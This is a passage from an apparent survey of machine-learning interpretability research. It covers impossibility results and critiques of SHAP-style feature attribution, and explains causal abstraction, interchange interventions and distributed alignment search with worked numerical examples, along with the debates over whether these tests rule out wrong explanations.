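The theorem makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, with some of the baseline lying outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line segments elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Now let a user apply any rule that turns the scores into a verdict, such as "rising" or "falling". Then

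(lowest chance of a correct verdict on a rising model) + (lowest chance of a correct verdict on a falling model) ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves ½ + ½ = 1 without looking at the scores.

This is a worst-case result, and the worst case might not arise in the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case, using simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random. Under their conditions, the sign of the score was wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

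Despite the theorem, all the usual methods recover the behaviour of a linear model. Plain gradients correctly show the effect of a sufficiently small change, even though they fail the sensitivity axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues had used against them. A user can also change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply. The scores also still correctly divide up the difference from the baseline.

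*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that linear scores can be expected to fail on highly non-linear models, and that the theorem does not make clear what to do instead. The paper proves its own impossibility result for very simple functions of correlated features, and uses that result to motivate a method that scores groups of features together. The first objection seems too strong, since the theorem's counterexamples can be built from a few straight-line segments.

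### Sufficient sets of inputs

A group of researchers in automated reasoning rejects SHAP's definition of importance and starts from logic. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a set S of features sufficient for a prediction f(x) if fixing them guarantees it:

for every possible input z, if z(i) = x(i) for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Marques-Silva and Huang call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

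Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example in which SHAP gets this backwards. The model has two yes-or-no features. Its output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ guarantees the output of 1, so {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient set and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally common, the averages that SHAP uses are

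v(none) = ¾, v(x₁) = 1, v(x₂) = 5/4, v(both) = 1

The score of x₁ is therefore ½(1 − ¾) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0, and the score of x₂ is ½(5/4 − ¾) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼. Although x₁ fixes the output, its score is zero because adding it first raises the average by ¼ and adding it second lowers the average by ¼.

Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common such conflicts are by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero score for at least one of the 16 possible inputs, and in 61.72 per cent, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. Across all combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in about 10 per cent of cases and had the highest score in about 0.2 per cent.

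The mildest conflict may not be an error, because the two definitions measure different things. When the loan model refuses someone with a clean record but no income, the record is irrelevant, since the lack of income guarantees refusal. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, SHAP still gives the record a score of ⅛, because a clean record raises an applicant's chances when their income is unknown. The score of zero for x₁ in the example above is harder to defend if people will read it as "not important".

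*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the likely objections that other versions of the Shapley value exist and that its counterexamples are toy classifiers. It replies that it uses the definition in the best-known papers. Létoffé and colleagues have since described counterexamples with continuous features and smoothly varying outputs, though these too are small functions built for the purpose. Some of SHAP's defenders point to its record in published science, and others suggest having experts check its results. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity does not establish rigour and that experts will make mistakes about complex models.

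They propose keeping the Shapley formula but setting v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x₁ then gets 1, and x₂ gets 0, as it should under their definition. The nuSHAP tool, which estimates these scores, is another method derived from a formal definition. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is about explaining the answers to database queries, also takes up the critique and suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value.

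To confirm that a set of features is sufficient, a program has to show that no input matching x on that set gets a different output. Fast algorithms can do this for some kinds of model, such as decision trees, but not for complex networks. For these networks, nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs. It took an average of 49 seconds for an image of a handwritten digit, compared with 281 for SHAP. But a set that is sufficient within the sample may fail on an input outside it, so the scores depend on the choice of sample, much as SHAP's depend on the choice of baseline. The two tools' rankings of the top features had an overlap of 0.84 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for a small dataset of flowers and no overlap for the digits.

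### Whether criticism reduced the use of SHAP

Critics had warned about SHAP well before the impossibility theorems. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argued that dividing a payoff among players is the wrong model for what people want from explanations, and advised against using the scores except in narrow settings. There is little sign that users took the advice. By May 2025, other works had cited Lundberg and Lee's paper more than 34,000 times, according to a passage that Létoffé and colleagues quote with dismay. Some of those citations are critical, so the count is only a rough guide to how widely SHAP is used.

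More direct evidence points the same way. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reviewed scientific papers that used explainable AI and found that 39 of 56 used SHAP. The share is probably lower across the field, because "SHAP" was one of the search terms. *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* (2025), a review of research on predicting start-up success, describes SHAP as the new mainstream technique there and says researchers increasingly value its basis in game theory. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, feature attribution was still the most popular class of methods.

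Researchers now cite the axioms to defend their methods. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) acknowledges Rudin's argument that post hoc explanations are unreliable for high-stakes decisions about individuals, but replies that its own scores inform policy for whole areas, where "Shapley-value guarantees provide sufficient faithfulness". The axioms guarantee only that the scores add up and treat features consistently, given a choice of how to handle missing ones. Changing a factor that scores highly for an area might therefore not lead more people there to take up broadband.

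## Causal abstraction and the methods built from it

Causal abstraction compares a network's internal steps with those of a simpler algorithm. The algorithm is a correct explanation if changing one of its steps has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. This comparison can distinguish the school method of addition from the one Anthropic's researchers found inside Claude. Integrated gradients and Shapley values depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, so they cannot make this distinction.

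### The definition

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025) sets out the theory for neural networks. It builds on general research into causality. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues defined when a detailed causal model and a simpler one are consistent descriptions of the same system. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern introduced a version in which each variable of the simpler model stands for its own group of variables in the detailed one. For example, a computer program is a simpler model of the hardware that runs it. The program leaves out nearly everything that happens in the circuits, but it correctly predicts what will follow if someone changes a stored value.

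The definition has four parts.

1. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. An algorithm that adds three numbers might compute S = a + b and then output S + c. A network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables.
2. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and overrides its rule. If c is 3 and we set S to 9, the algorithm outputs 12 whatever a and b are.
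3. An alignment map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. It assigns a group of activations to each of the algorithm's variables and specifies which value each pattern of activations stands for. It ignores any activations left over. A companion map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.
4. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

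In symbols, the last requirement is

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i), for every intervention i that ω can translate

If this holds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment map, though it may not be under a different one.

### Interchange interventions

A researcher could set an activation to any value, but most values have no counterpart in the algorithm, so researchers usually use values that the network itself produces. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, the base, but set part of it to the value it has on another input, the source.

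Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). On the source, S is 4 + 5 = 9. If we run the algorithm on the base but set S to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Suppose we think one of a network's activations, h, plays the role of S. We record h while the network processes (4, 5, 6), then run the network on (1, 2, 3) with h replaced by the recorded value. An output of 12 is evidence that we are right.

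It is only weak evidence, because the outputs can match by accident. Suppose the network really adds b and c first, so that h = b + c, and then adds a. The swap gives 1 + (5 + 6) = 12, which is what our mistaken explanation predicts. A source of (4, 5, 7) reveals the mistake, since the algorithm still gives 12 but the network now gives 1 + 12 = 13. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

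IIA = (number of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) ÷ (number of swaps tested)

If a, b and c are random digits from 0 to 9, the mistaken explanation has an IIA of 6.7 per cent, even though the network and the algorithm both add every set of numbers correctly. An IIA of 100 per cent over all possible swaps means the abstraction holds. Complex networks rarely reach that, so researchers use IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness.

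### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this test into a training method, interchange intervention training. The researcher picks an algorithm, decides which activations should carry each of its variables, and trains the network to give the algorithm's output after every swap:

loss = sum over base–source pairs of the difference between the network's output and the algorithm's output after the swap

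The paper states that this loss "falls out directly from the causal abstraction definition" and proves that zero loss guarantees a causal abstraction. A Stanford AI Lab blog post likewise presents the method as an extension of the theory. By the inventors' own account, then, the method followed from the definition.

Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1:

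h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

output "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1

The network is right on all four possible input pairs. The algorithm has one variable for each of the inputs x₁ and x₂, which h₁ and h₂ are supposed to carry in the network. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and h₁ is copied from the source to the base. With the matching swap, the algorithm has two true values and outputs "true". The network has h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 swaps fail, for an IIA of 81.25 per cent. A single training step raised the IIA to 100 per cent without changing any of the network's outputs when nothing is swapped.

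A harder test used images of four handwritten digits in a square, where the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions (the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3, for instance), and the test images contained the missing combinations. A network with ordinary training scored 99 per cent on the training images and 0 per cent on the test images. A network with interchange intervention training scored 93.93 per cent on the test images.

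Most of that gain depended on swaps between positions, such as copying the activations for a 2 at the bottom left to the top right. These swaps expose the network to combinations missing from the training images. Without them, test accuracy was 0.09 per cent. Cutting up the training images and moving the digits around worked about as well as the full method, with 90.90 per cent accuracy. The method had a clearer advantage on a language task, in which a network judged the logical relation between two sentences. Extra training data produced perfect answers but a very low IIA, while interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100 per cent. So the definition helped to produce a network whose internal steps were known, which more data had not done.

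The method has since become part of *pyvene* (2024), a software library for intervening on networks. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method in models for people with type 1 diabetes.

### Distributed alignment search

To explain a network without changing it, a researcher has to find the alignment map. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) identified two weaknesses in earlier searches. Researchers had tried candidate maps one at a time and had assumed that each variable occupies its own set of neurons (units that each hold a single activation).

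A small network shows why the assumption matters. It again outputs "true" only if both inputs are 1, but it rotates the inputs by 20 degrees on the way:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

Each neuron now contains a mixture of both inputs. If we copy h₁ from the source (1, 1) into a run on the base (0, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network outputs "false", although the algorithm outputs "true". But if we first rotate the axes back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂, and every swap succeeds. The network does follow the algorithm, and the first swap failed only because we copied a single neuron.

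Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations h(base) and h(source) at a chosen layer.
2. Measure both along k perpendicular directions, which form the rows of a matrix R.
3. Replace the base's values along those directions with the source's, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Let the network finish its run, and compare its output with the algorithm's.
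5. Adjust R to reduce the difference, then repeat with other pairs. The network's weights never change.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

new activations = h(base) + Rᵀ(R h(source) − R h(base))

where Rᵀ converts values along the k directions back into ordinary activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates. Its inventors took the loss from interchange intervention training and used it to train the alignment map instead of the network, so DAS also came from the definition.

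They tried it on a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Several algorithms solve this task perfectly. The table shows the highest IIA for each, from 0 to 1, where guessing would give about 0.5.

| What the algorithm computes along the way | DAS | Brute-force search over groups of neurons | Neuron-based map closest to the one DAS found |
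|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The DAS figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs. Even so, IIA clearly distinguished between explanations that the network's ordinary answers could not separate. A researcher who searched only among neurons would have wrongly rejected the explanation that scored 1.00.

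A second experiment showed that a perfect IIA can also be misleading. A language model judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word, such as "dog" in place of "mammal". DAS found a part of the activations with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word implies the second". Geiger and colleagues then ran a second search inside that part and found that it split almost perfectly into one piece that stored the first word and another that stored the second. The model had stored both words but had not yet computed the relation between them. The same check on the matching task found no such split.

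They also ran DAS on random, untrained networks. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer has many directions to choose from. Mathematicians have since proved that if the alignment map can be any function, the definition rules out almost nothing.

### Larger models and a revised theory

Researchers using DAS propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) labels "what-then-where". They must still make some choices about the search, including the number of directions, k. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), which looks for variables that represent numbers, trains with several values of k and keeps the best, but this is slow for a large model. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023)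 introduced Boundless DAS, which learns how many directions each variable needs, and applied it to the language model Alpaca. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes later versions that added training to isolate one attribute from others and a second network to search across the words of a prompt.

DAS did not fit the theory that had inspired it. Existing definitions gave each variable a separate group of activations, but the directions that DAS finds can all involve the same neurons. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues call this a shortcoming of the theory and, prompted by the success of DAS, extend the definition to cover it.

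### Representation finetuning

Finetuning is extra training that adapts a model to a particular task, usually by changing its weights. Representation finetuning, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the weights alone and learns an edit to the activations. Its main version uses the formula

new activations = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

This is the DAS formula, except that the new values come from a learned function, Wh + b, instead of a source input, R h(source). Training adjusts R, W and b to improve the model's performance on its task. There is no algorithm to compare the model with, so IIA can't be computed.

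Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits causal abstraction with improving the steering of language models. Potts helped develop the theory and is not a neutral judge, but the shared formula supports the claim for representation finetuning. Representation finetuning uses the same technique for editing activations, but without the requirement that made it a test of an explanation.

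That requirement matters because controlling a network is easier than explaining it. Suppose some of a network's activations have the same value on every input. Swapping them between inputs changes nothing, so they play no part in how the network tells inputs apart. But adding a large number to them might still change its behaviour dramatically. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues accept that such edits can show how to control a network's reasoning without revealing what the reasoning is.

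### Methods the theory described afterwards

*Causal Abstraction* also describes about a dozen existing methods in terms of the theory, including LIME, integrated gradients, sparse autoencoders and causal scrubbing (a test of circuits). The definition was applied to these methods after they were developed, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that neither LIME nor integrated gradients began as a method for the causal analysis of networks.

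Activation patching is more closely related to causal abstraction. It usually means copying activations from one run of a network into another, which is called an interchange intervention in causal abstraction. But some of its early users, in 2020, took it from mediation analysis, an established technique for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the theory, mediation analysis is a special case in which the algorithm is a simple chain from input to intermediate variable to output. Geiger and colleagues suggest using "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" interchangeably, although other researchers also apply "activation patching" to ablations and other edits.

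Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, have less in common with the definition. An SAE's training rewards it for rewriting activations as a few active features and accurately reconstructing the originals from them. This training involves neither an algorithm nor an intervention. Under the theory, an SAE counts as a change of coordinates, like the rotation in DAS, only if its reconstruction is perfect. In practice it never is, so SAEs fit the theory only approximately.

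Redescribing a method in this way can still clarify what it leaves out. LIME corresponds to a causal model with only two variables, an input and an output, so it does not describe the steps between them. An ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how. The theory is less helpful for choosing a measure of how closely an abstraction holds. A researcher must decide how to compare outputs, which interventions to include and how to average the results. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave these choices open because the right measure depends on the situation. Two researchers can therefore accept the theory and still disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

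### RAVEL and MIB

Benchmarks fix those choices for everyone. RAVEL (Huang et al., 2024) tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity from the others. Suppose the base prompt asks which continent Paris is in, and the source prompt is about Tokyo. Copying the part of the source activations that supposedly carries the continent should change the answer from Europe to Asia. If the base prompt instead asks which language people speak in Paris, the same swap should leave the answer as French. A method that copied all the activations would fail this second test, even if it passed the first.

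MIB, a broader benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, includes a multiple-choice task. As Muratore and Mathis describe it, one prompt says that coconuts are brown and asks what colour they are, with four colours labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the answer is C. In the source prompt, the labels are K, B, Q and D, and the fourth option is correct. The swap should change the model's answer from C to A if the method has found the variable for the position of the right answer, or to D if it has found the label instead.

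Mueller and colleagues found that DAS was the best method for locating variables and that SAE features were no better than single neurons. This counts against using SAEs to find a variable that the researcher already has in mind. But the comparison favors DAS, because DAS trains on interchange interventions like those in the test, while SAE training uses no information about the target variable.

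Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA depends only on the answer the algorithm gives after a swap, not on the algorithm's steps. Their own method therefore omits the algorithm. For the coconut task, the researcher only lists the possible answers and states that a swap should transfer the position from source to base. The expected answers come from the model itself. On MIB, the method performed as well as supervised alignment given the same data and training budget. After additional training for control, it could also produce 94.8 per cent of the requested answers on new prompts, without a source prompt.

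This makes the approach usable for tasks that nobody knows how to write as an algorithm. It also means that a high IIA is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two algorithms that compute a variable differently but predict the same answers after every swap of that variable will always get the same score.

### Where an explanation fails, and how sure to be

An IIA of 78 per cent could mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most inputs and useless for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They take the inputs that the network answers correctly and link each pair for which swaps in both directions give the result that the algorithm predicts. They then look for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of the possible links exist. The explanation works inside this group, and they train a classifier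 to distinguish its members from the other inputs.

In their first example, a small language model learned to compute

output = (p and q) or r

where p, q and r are each true half the time. DAS found a place in the network that seemed to carry the final output, with an IIA of about 78 per cent. The inputs fell into two groups, according to whether "p and q" was true. Swaps within either group nearly always worked, but swaps between groups often failed.

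The likely reason is that this part of the network carries only r. When "p and q" is false, the output equals r, so the two cannot be told apart. When "p and q" is true, the output is true whatever r is, so swaps within that group cannot fail. If this part carried exactly r, the expected IIA would be 81 per cent, close to the measured figure. The researchers therefore added "p and q" to the algorithm as a separate variable, found it elsewhere in the network, and repeated the procedure until they had recovered the whole formula. From a single score, they could have learned only that their first explanation was imperfect.

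Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with a more basic problem, which is that researchers usually report IIA from a sample of swaps without a margin of error. For n randomly chosen swaps, with n fixed in advance, the true IIA lies within

√( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n )

of the measured one, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 swaps and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured IIA of 90 per cent could really be anything from about 86 to 94. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 18,000 swaps.

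The formula does not hold if researchers check the results as they come in and stop when they like what they see. Asiaee gives a wider margin, 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps, that remains valid however often they check. A version that accounts for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in Asiaee's experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on the swaps most likely to fail, if they give those swaps less weight in the average. When Asiaee applied these methods to circuits in the language model GPT-2 Small, some apparent differences between interpretability methods had no statistical support.

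Each guarantee applies only to the kind of swap the researcher sampled. Swapping half of the algorithm's variables at a time is a much more severe test than swapping a tenth of them. The same explanation can have a high IIA on one test and a low one on the other, so Asiaee asks researchers to report which interventions they sampled along with the score.

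## Whether causal abstraction rules anything out

A high IIA is evidence for an explanation only if a wrong explanation would have scored lower. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the alignment map to make swaps succeed, so a high score might reflect that training rather than how the network works. Its inventors saw a sign of this in 2023, when DAS raised the IIA of large untrained networks.

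### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences and digital images can.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
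3. At every layer, each possible output can be produced by some setting of the activations.
4. The network is big enough to hold the algorithm, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Some layers discard information, which breaks the second assumption, and some language models may be unable to output every word in their vocabulary, which would break the third. Sutter and colleagues argue that both assumptions are reasonable in practice. They also prove that the second almost always holds for transformers (the design behind most language models) before training, if rounding is ignored.

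The proof shows how to build the map. For example, an algorithm might compute S = a + b and then output S + c, while a network adds the three numbers in some other way.

1. Since different inputs give different activations, a layer's activations identify the input. The map rewrites them as new coordinates, each of which is a code for the whole input, like a serial number.
2. One coordinate stands for S. On the input (4, 5, 6) it holds the code for (4, 5, 6), which is enough to work out that S is 9.
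3. Copy that coordinate into a run on (1, 2, 3). The result mixes the codes of two inputs. The network never produces this mixture on its own, so we are still free to choose which activations it translates back into.
4. The algorithm's answer after the swap is 9 + 3 = 12. By the third assumption, some activations make the network output 12, so we choose those.

We can do the same for every other pair of inputs, because there are always unused activations. Every swap then succeeds, but only because we worked out the algorithm's answers ourselves and built them into the map.

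With no limit on the map, the definition therefore rules out only algorithms that give different answers from the network or are too big to fit inside it. That makes it hardly stricter than comparing inputs and outputs. It could no longer be used to distinguish the school method of addition from the one inside Claude, and making such distinctions was the main reason to prefer it.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) had raised a similar problem. They argued that if carrying out a computation is defined loosely enough, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. For example, the successive states of a rock could be labeled with the steps of a program. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations among the object's parts must also match those in the program. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding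 and Icard regard the new theorem as an even stronger argument of the kind Putnam and Searle made, because causal abstraction already includes a causal requirement.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity on some of the smaller Pythia language models, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names.

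With a complex enough map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100 per cent even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, since it assumes the network solves the task. But after a swap, the later layers receive activations that depend partly on the map, so a powerful map can make up for an ability the network lacks.

The simplest map that works may still reveal something about the network. The largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map, a reversible network of eight layers, had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Maps of one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to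 take this as support for linear maps, but could not find a formal justification.

They also returned to the matching task from the first DAS experiments, in which a small network tests whether two pairs of objects either both match or both don't. With linear maps, the IIA for whether each pair matches fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the information is easier to find earlier in the network. With complex maps, the drop disappeared. On untrained networks, the most complex map reached an IIA over 80 per cent.

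One algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, failed with every map. Its IIA stayed around 50 per cent, which is chance. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not complex enough, because the information seems to be present in the activations. So the maps that researchers can train today still rule out some algorithms that should pass according to the theorem.

### Pathways that a network does not normally use

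Linear maps had already caused a dispute. In 2023, Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda argued that a swap along a learned direction can create an "interpretability illusion", in which the output changes as predicted but by way of a pathway that is normally inactive. A network with three units shows how this can happen:

h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and h₃ alone is responsible for this. The first unit also holds x but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero.

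If x is 3 in the base and 7 in the source, swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ raises both units by 2, so the activations change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as if we had copied h₃ from the source. A researcher could conclude that the network stores x along this direction, although h₃ has not changed.

Wu and colleagues, including several inventors of DAS, replied in 2024. According to the summary of the exchange in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Makelov and colleagues considered such explanations unfaithful because they rely on directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues countered that later layers may also ignore part of a direction that the network really uses. For example, if an earlier layer writes a variable equally to two units and the next layer reads only one of them, the variable's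 direction includes an ignored part, and a rule against ignored parts would reject a correct explanation. Wu and colleagues also argued that the way Makelov and colleagues ran their tests might have produced the illusions in real models.

Makelov and colleagues did not reject subspace patching (the name for such swaps), and they presented a case where it worked because earlier research had located the feature. Wu and colleagues rejected the word "illusion" but credited the examples with moving the field forward. Geiger was an author of both papers. The two sides still disagree about whether a pathway that no ordinary input activates is part of how the network works. The definition of causal abstraction does not settle this, because the swap passes its test whichever side is right.

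### Activations outside their normal range

In the three-unit example, the swap sets h₂ to 2, a value it never has in ordinary use. Interchange interventions copy activations from real runs, which is supposed to avoid unrealistic values, but a mixture of activations from two real runs may not resemble any real run.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that it is hard to swap parts of a network's activations without producing activations outside their natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same thing happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. The paper also found activations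 outside the natural range in tests of three common techniques, including a version of DAS and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them.

Leaving the range is harmless if the difference has no effect on the rest of the network. The paper calls it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to give the predicted answer, or if it changes behaviour in situations that the researcher did not test. Whether a swap is harmful also depends on what the researcher is claiming. If later layers cancel out a change, for instance, it does not affect a claim about the final output, but it could mislead someone studying the layers in between.

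As a partial remedy, the paper adds a term to the training loss that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, the added term reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. On artificial tasks, a modified version of the term also improved results on unfamiliar inputs.

### Several explanations of one network

Even a perfect test result may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that several algorithms could match the same small network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that two causal models can have more than one alignment map between them.

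Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example based on the matching task. Suppose a network's middle layer computes P (whether the first pair matches) and Q (the final answer), and the network then outputs Q. A different algorithm computes P and R (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether P and R agree.

The network has no unit for R, but a map can construct it, because R is true exactly when P and Q agree. Suppose P is true and Q is false in the base, so R is false. If we set R to true and keep P, the map translates this into setting Q to true. The network then outputs "true", as the second algorithm predicts, and their outputs match for every other swap too.

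Someone who only wants to control the network's output can use either description, but other evidence is needed to tell which steps the network takes, including whether it works out if the second pair matches. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people would deny that the network follows the second algorithm.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) see this as a general feature of evidence about networks. Such evidence can narrow the possible explanations only to a group that the available tests cannot distinguish. They compare the explanations in such a group to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. They recommend that researchers state which group of explanations their evidence supports, instead of presenting one member as the only answer.

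### Restricting maps to linear ones

An obvious defence is to allow only linear maps, whose new coordinates are weighted sums of the old ones. This blocks the proof of the theorem. It also blocks the trick in the matching example, because no weighted sum of P and Q shows whether they agree.

The restriction makes sense if the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store information linearly, is true. One argument for the hypothesis is that later layers can easily read information stored this way. Linear methods have also found variables for sentiment, arithmetic, factual recall and much else. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that this research assumes any relevant variable can be found with linear maps, so it could have missed variables stored in other ways.

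The linear representation hypothesis has some known exceptions. Small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols can store each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a distance along that direction, so symbols in different positions form layers like those of an onion. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which researchers had used interventions to confirm that a large pretrained language model stored a variable non-linearly. Sutter, Yao and colleagues, however, see growing evidence that the hypothesis is too restrictive for such models.

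They also showed that linear maps can pass the test for the wrong reason. In their thought experiment, a language model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but doesn't connect to anything later in the network. They then test the false explanation that female subjects take plural verbs.

Suppose the gender unit is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". A second coordinate is −1 for any singular subject, and the model writes "are" when this coordinate is positive. The activations are then (−2, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for "woman". If we replace the component of "man" along the direction halfway between the two axes with that of "woman", both coordinates of "man" rise by 2, giving (0, 1), and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb,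 although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature, because it combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. The illusions Makelov and colleagues described are a special case. In general, the second direction may be one the network uses all the time, so the swapped activations need not be far from natural ones. Checking for activations outside the normal range could therefore miss a parasite feature.

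A linear map can provably create a parasite feature whenever the two directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart along them. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers the rotations that DAS normally uses. In experiments on real language models, rotations had some success matching the false gender rule, but not consistently. Maps that added a small linear adjustment in two dimensions did much better.

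The same maps produced a more plausible false result in arithmetic. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, correctly adds two-digit numbers 99.1 per cent of the time. The benchmark MIB proposes that a model might do this with a variable that records whether to carry a 1. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible maps seemed to succeed. For example, 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not. Copying the supposed variable from the second sum to the first changed the model's answer from 91 to 81.

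When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with about 99.1 per cent when they removed two random dimensions. The model evidently does not need the supposed carry variable to add. This is strong evidence that it does not use the variable, but not proof, since other parts of a language model can sometimes compensate for a missing one. The model may also have a real carry variable that it stores non-linearly.

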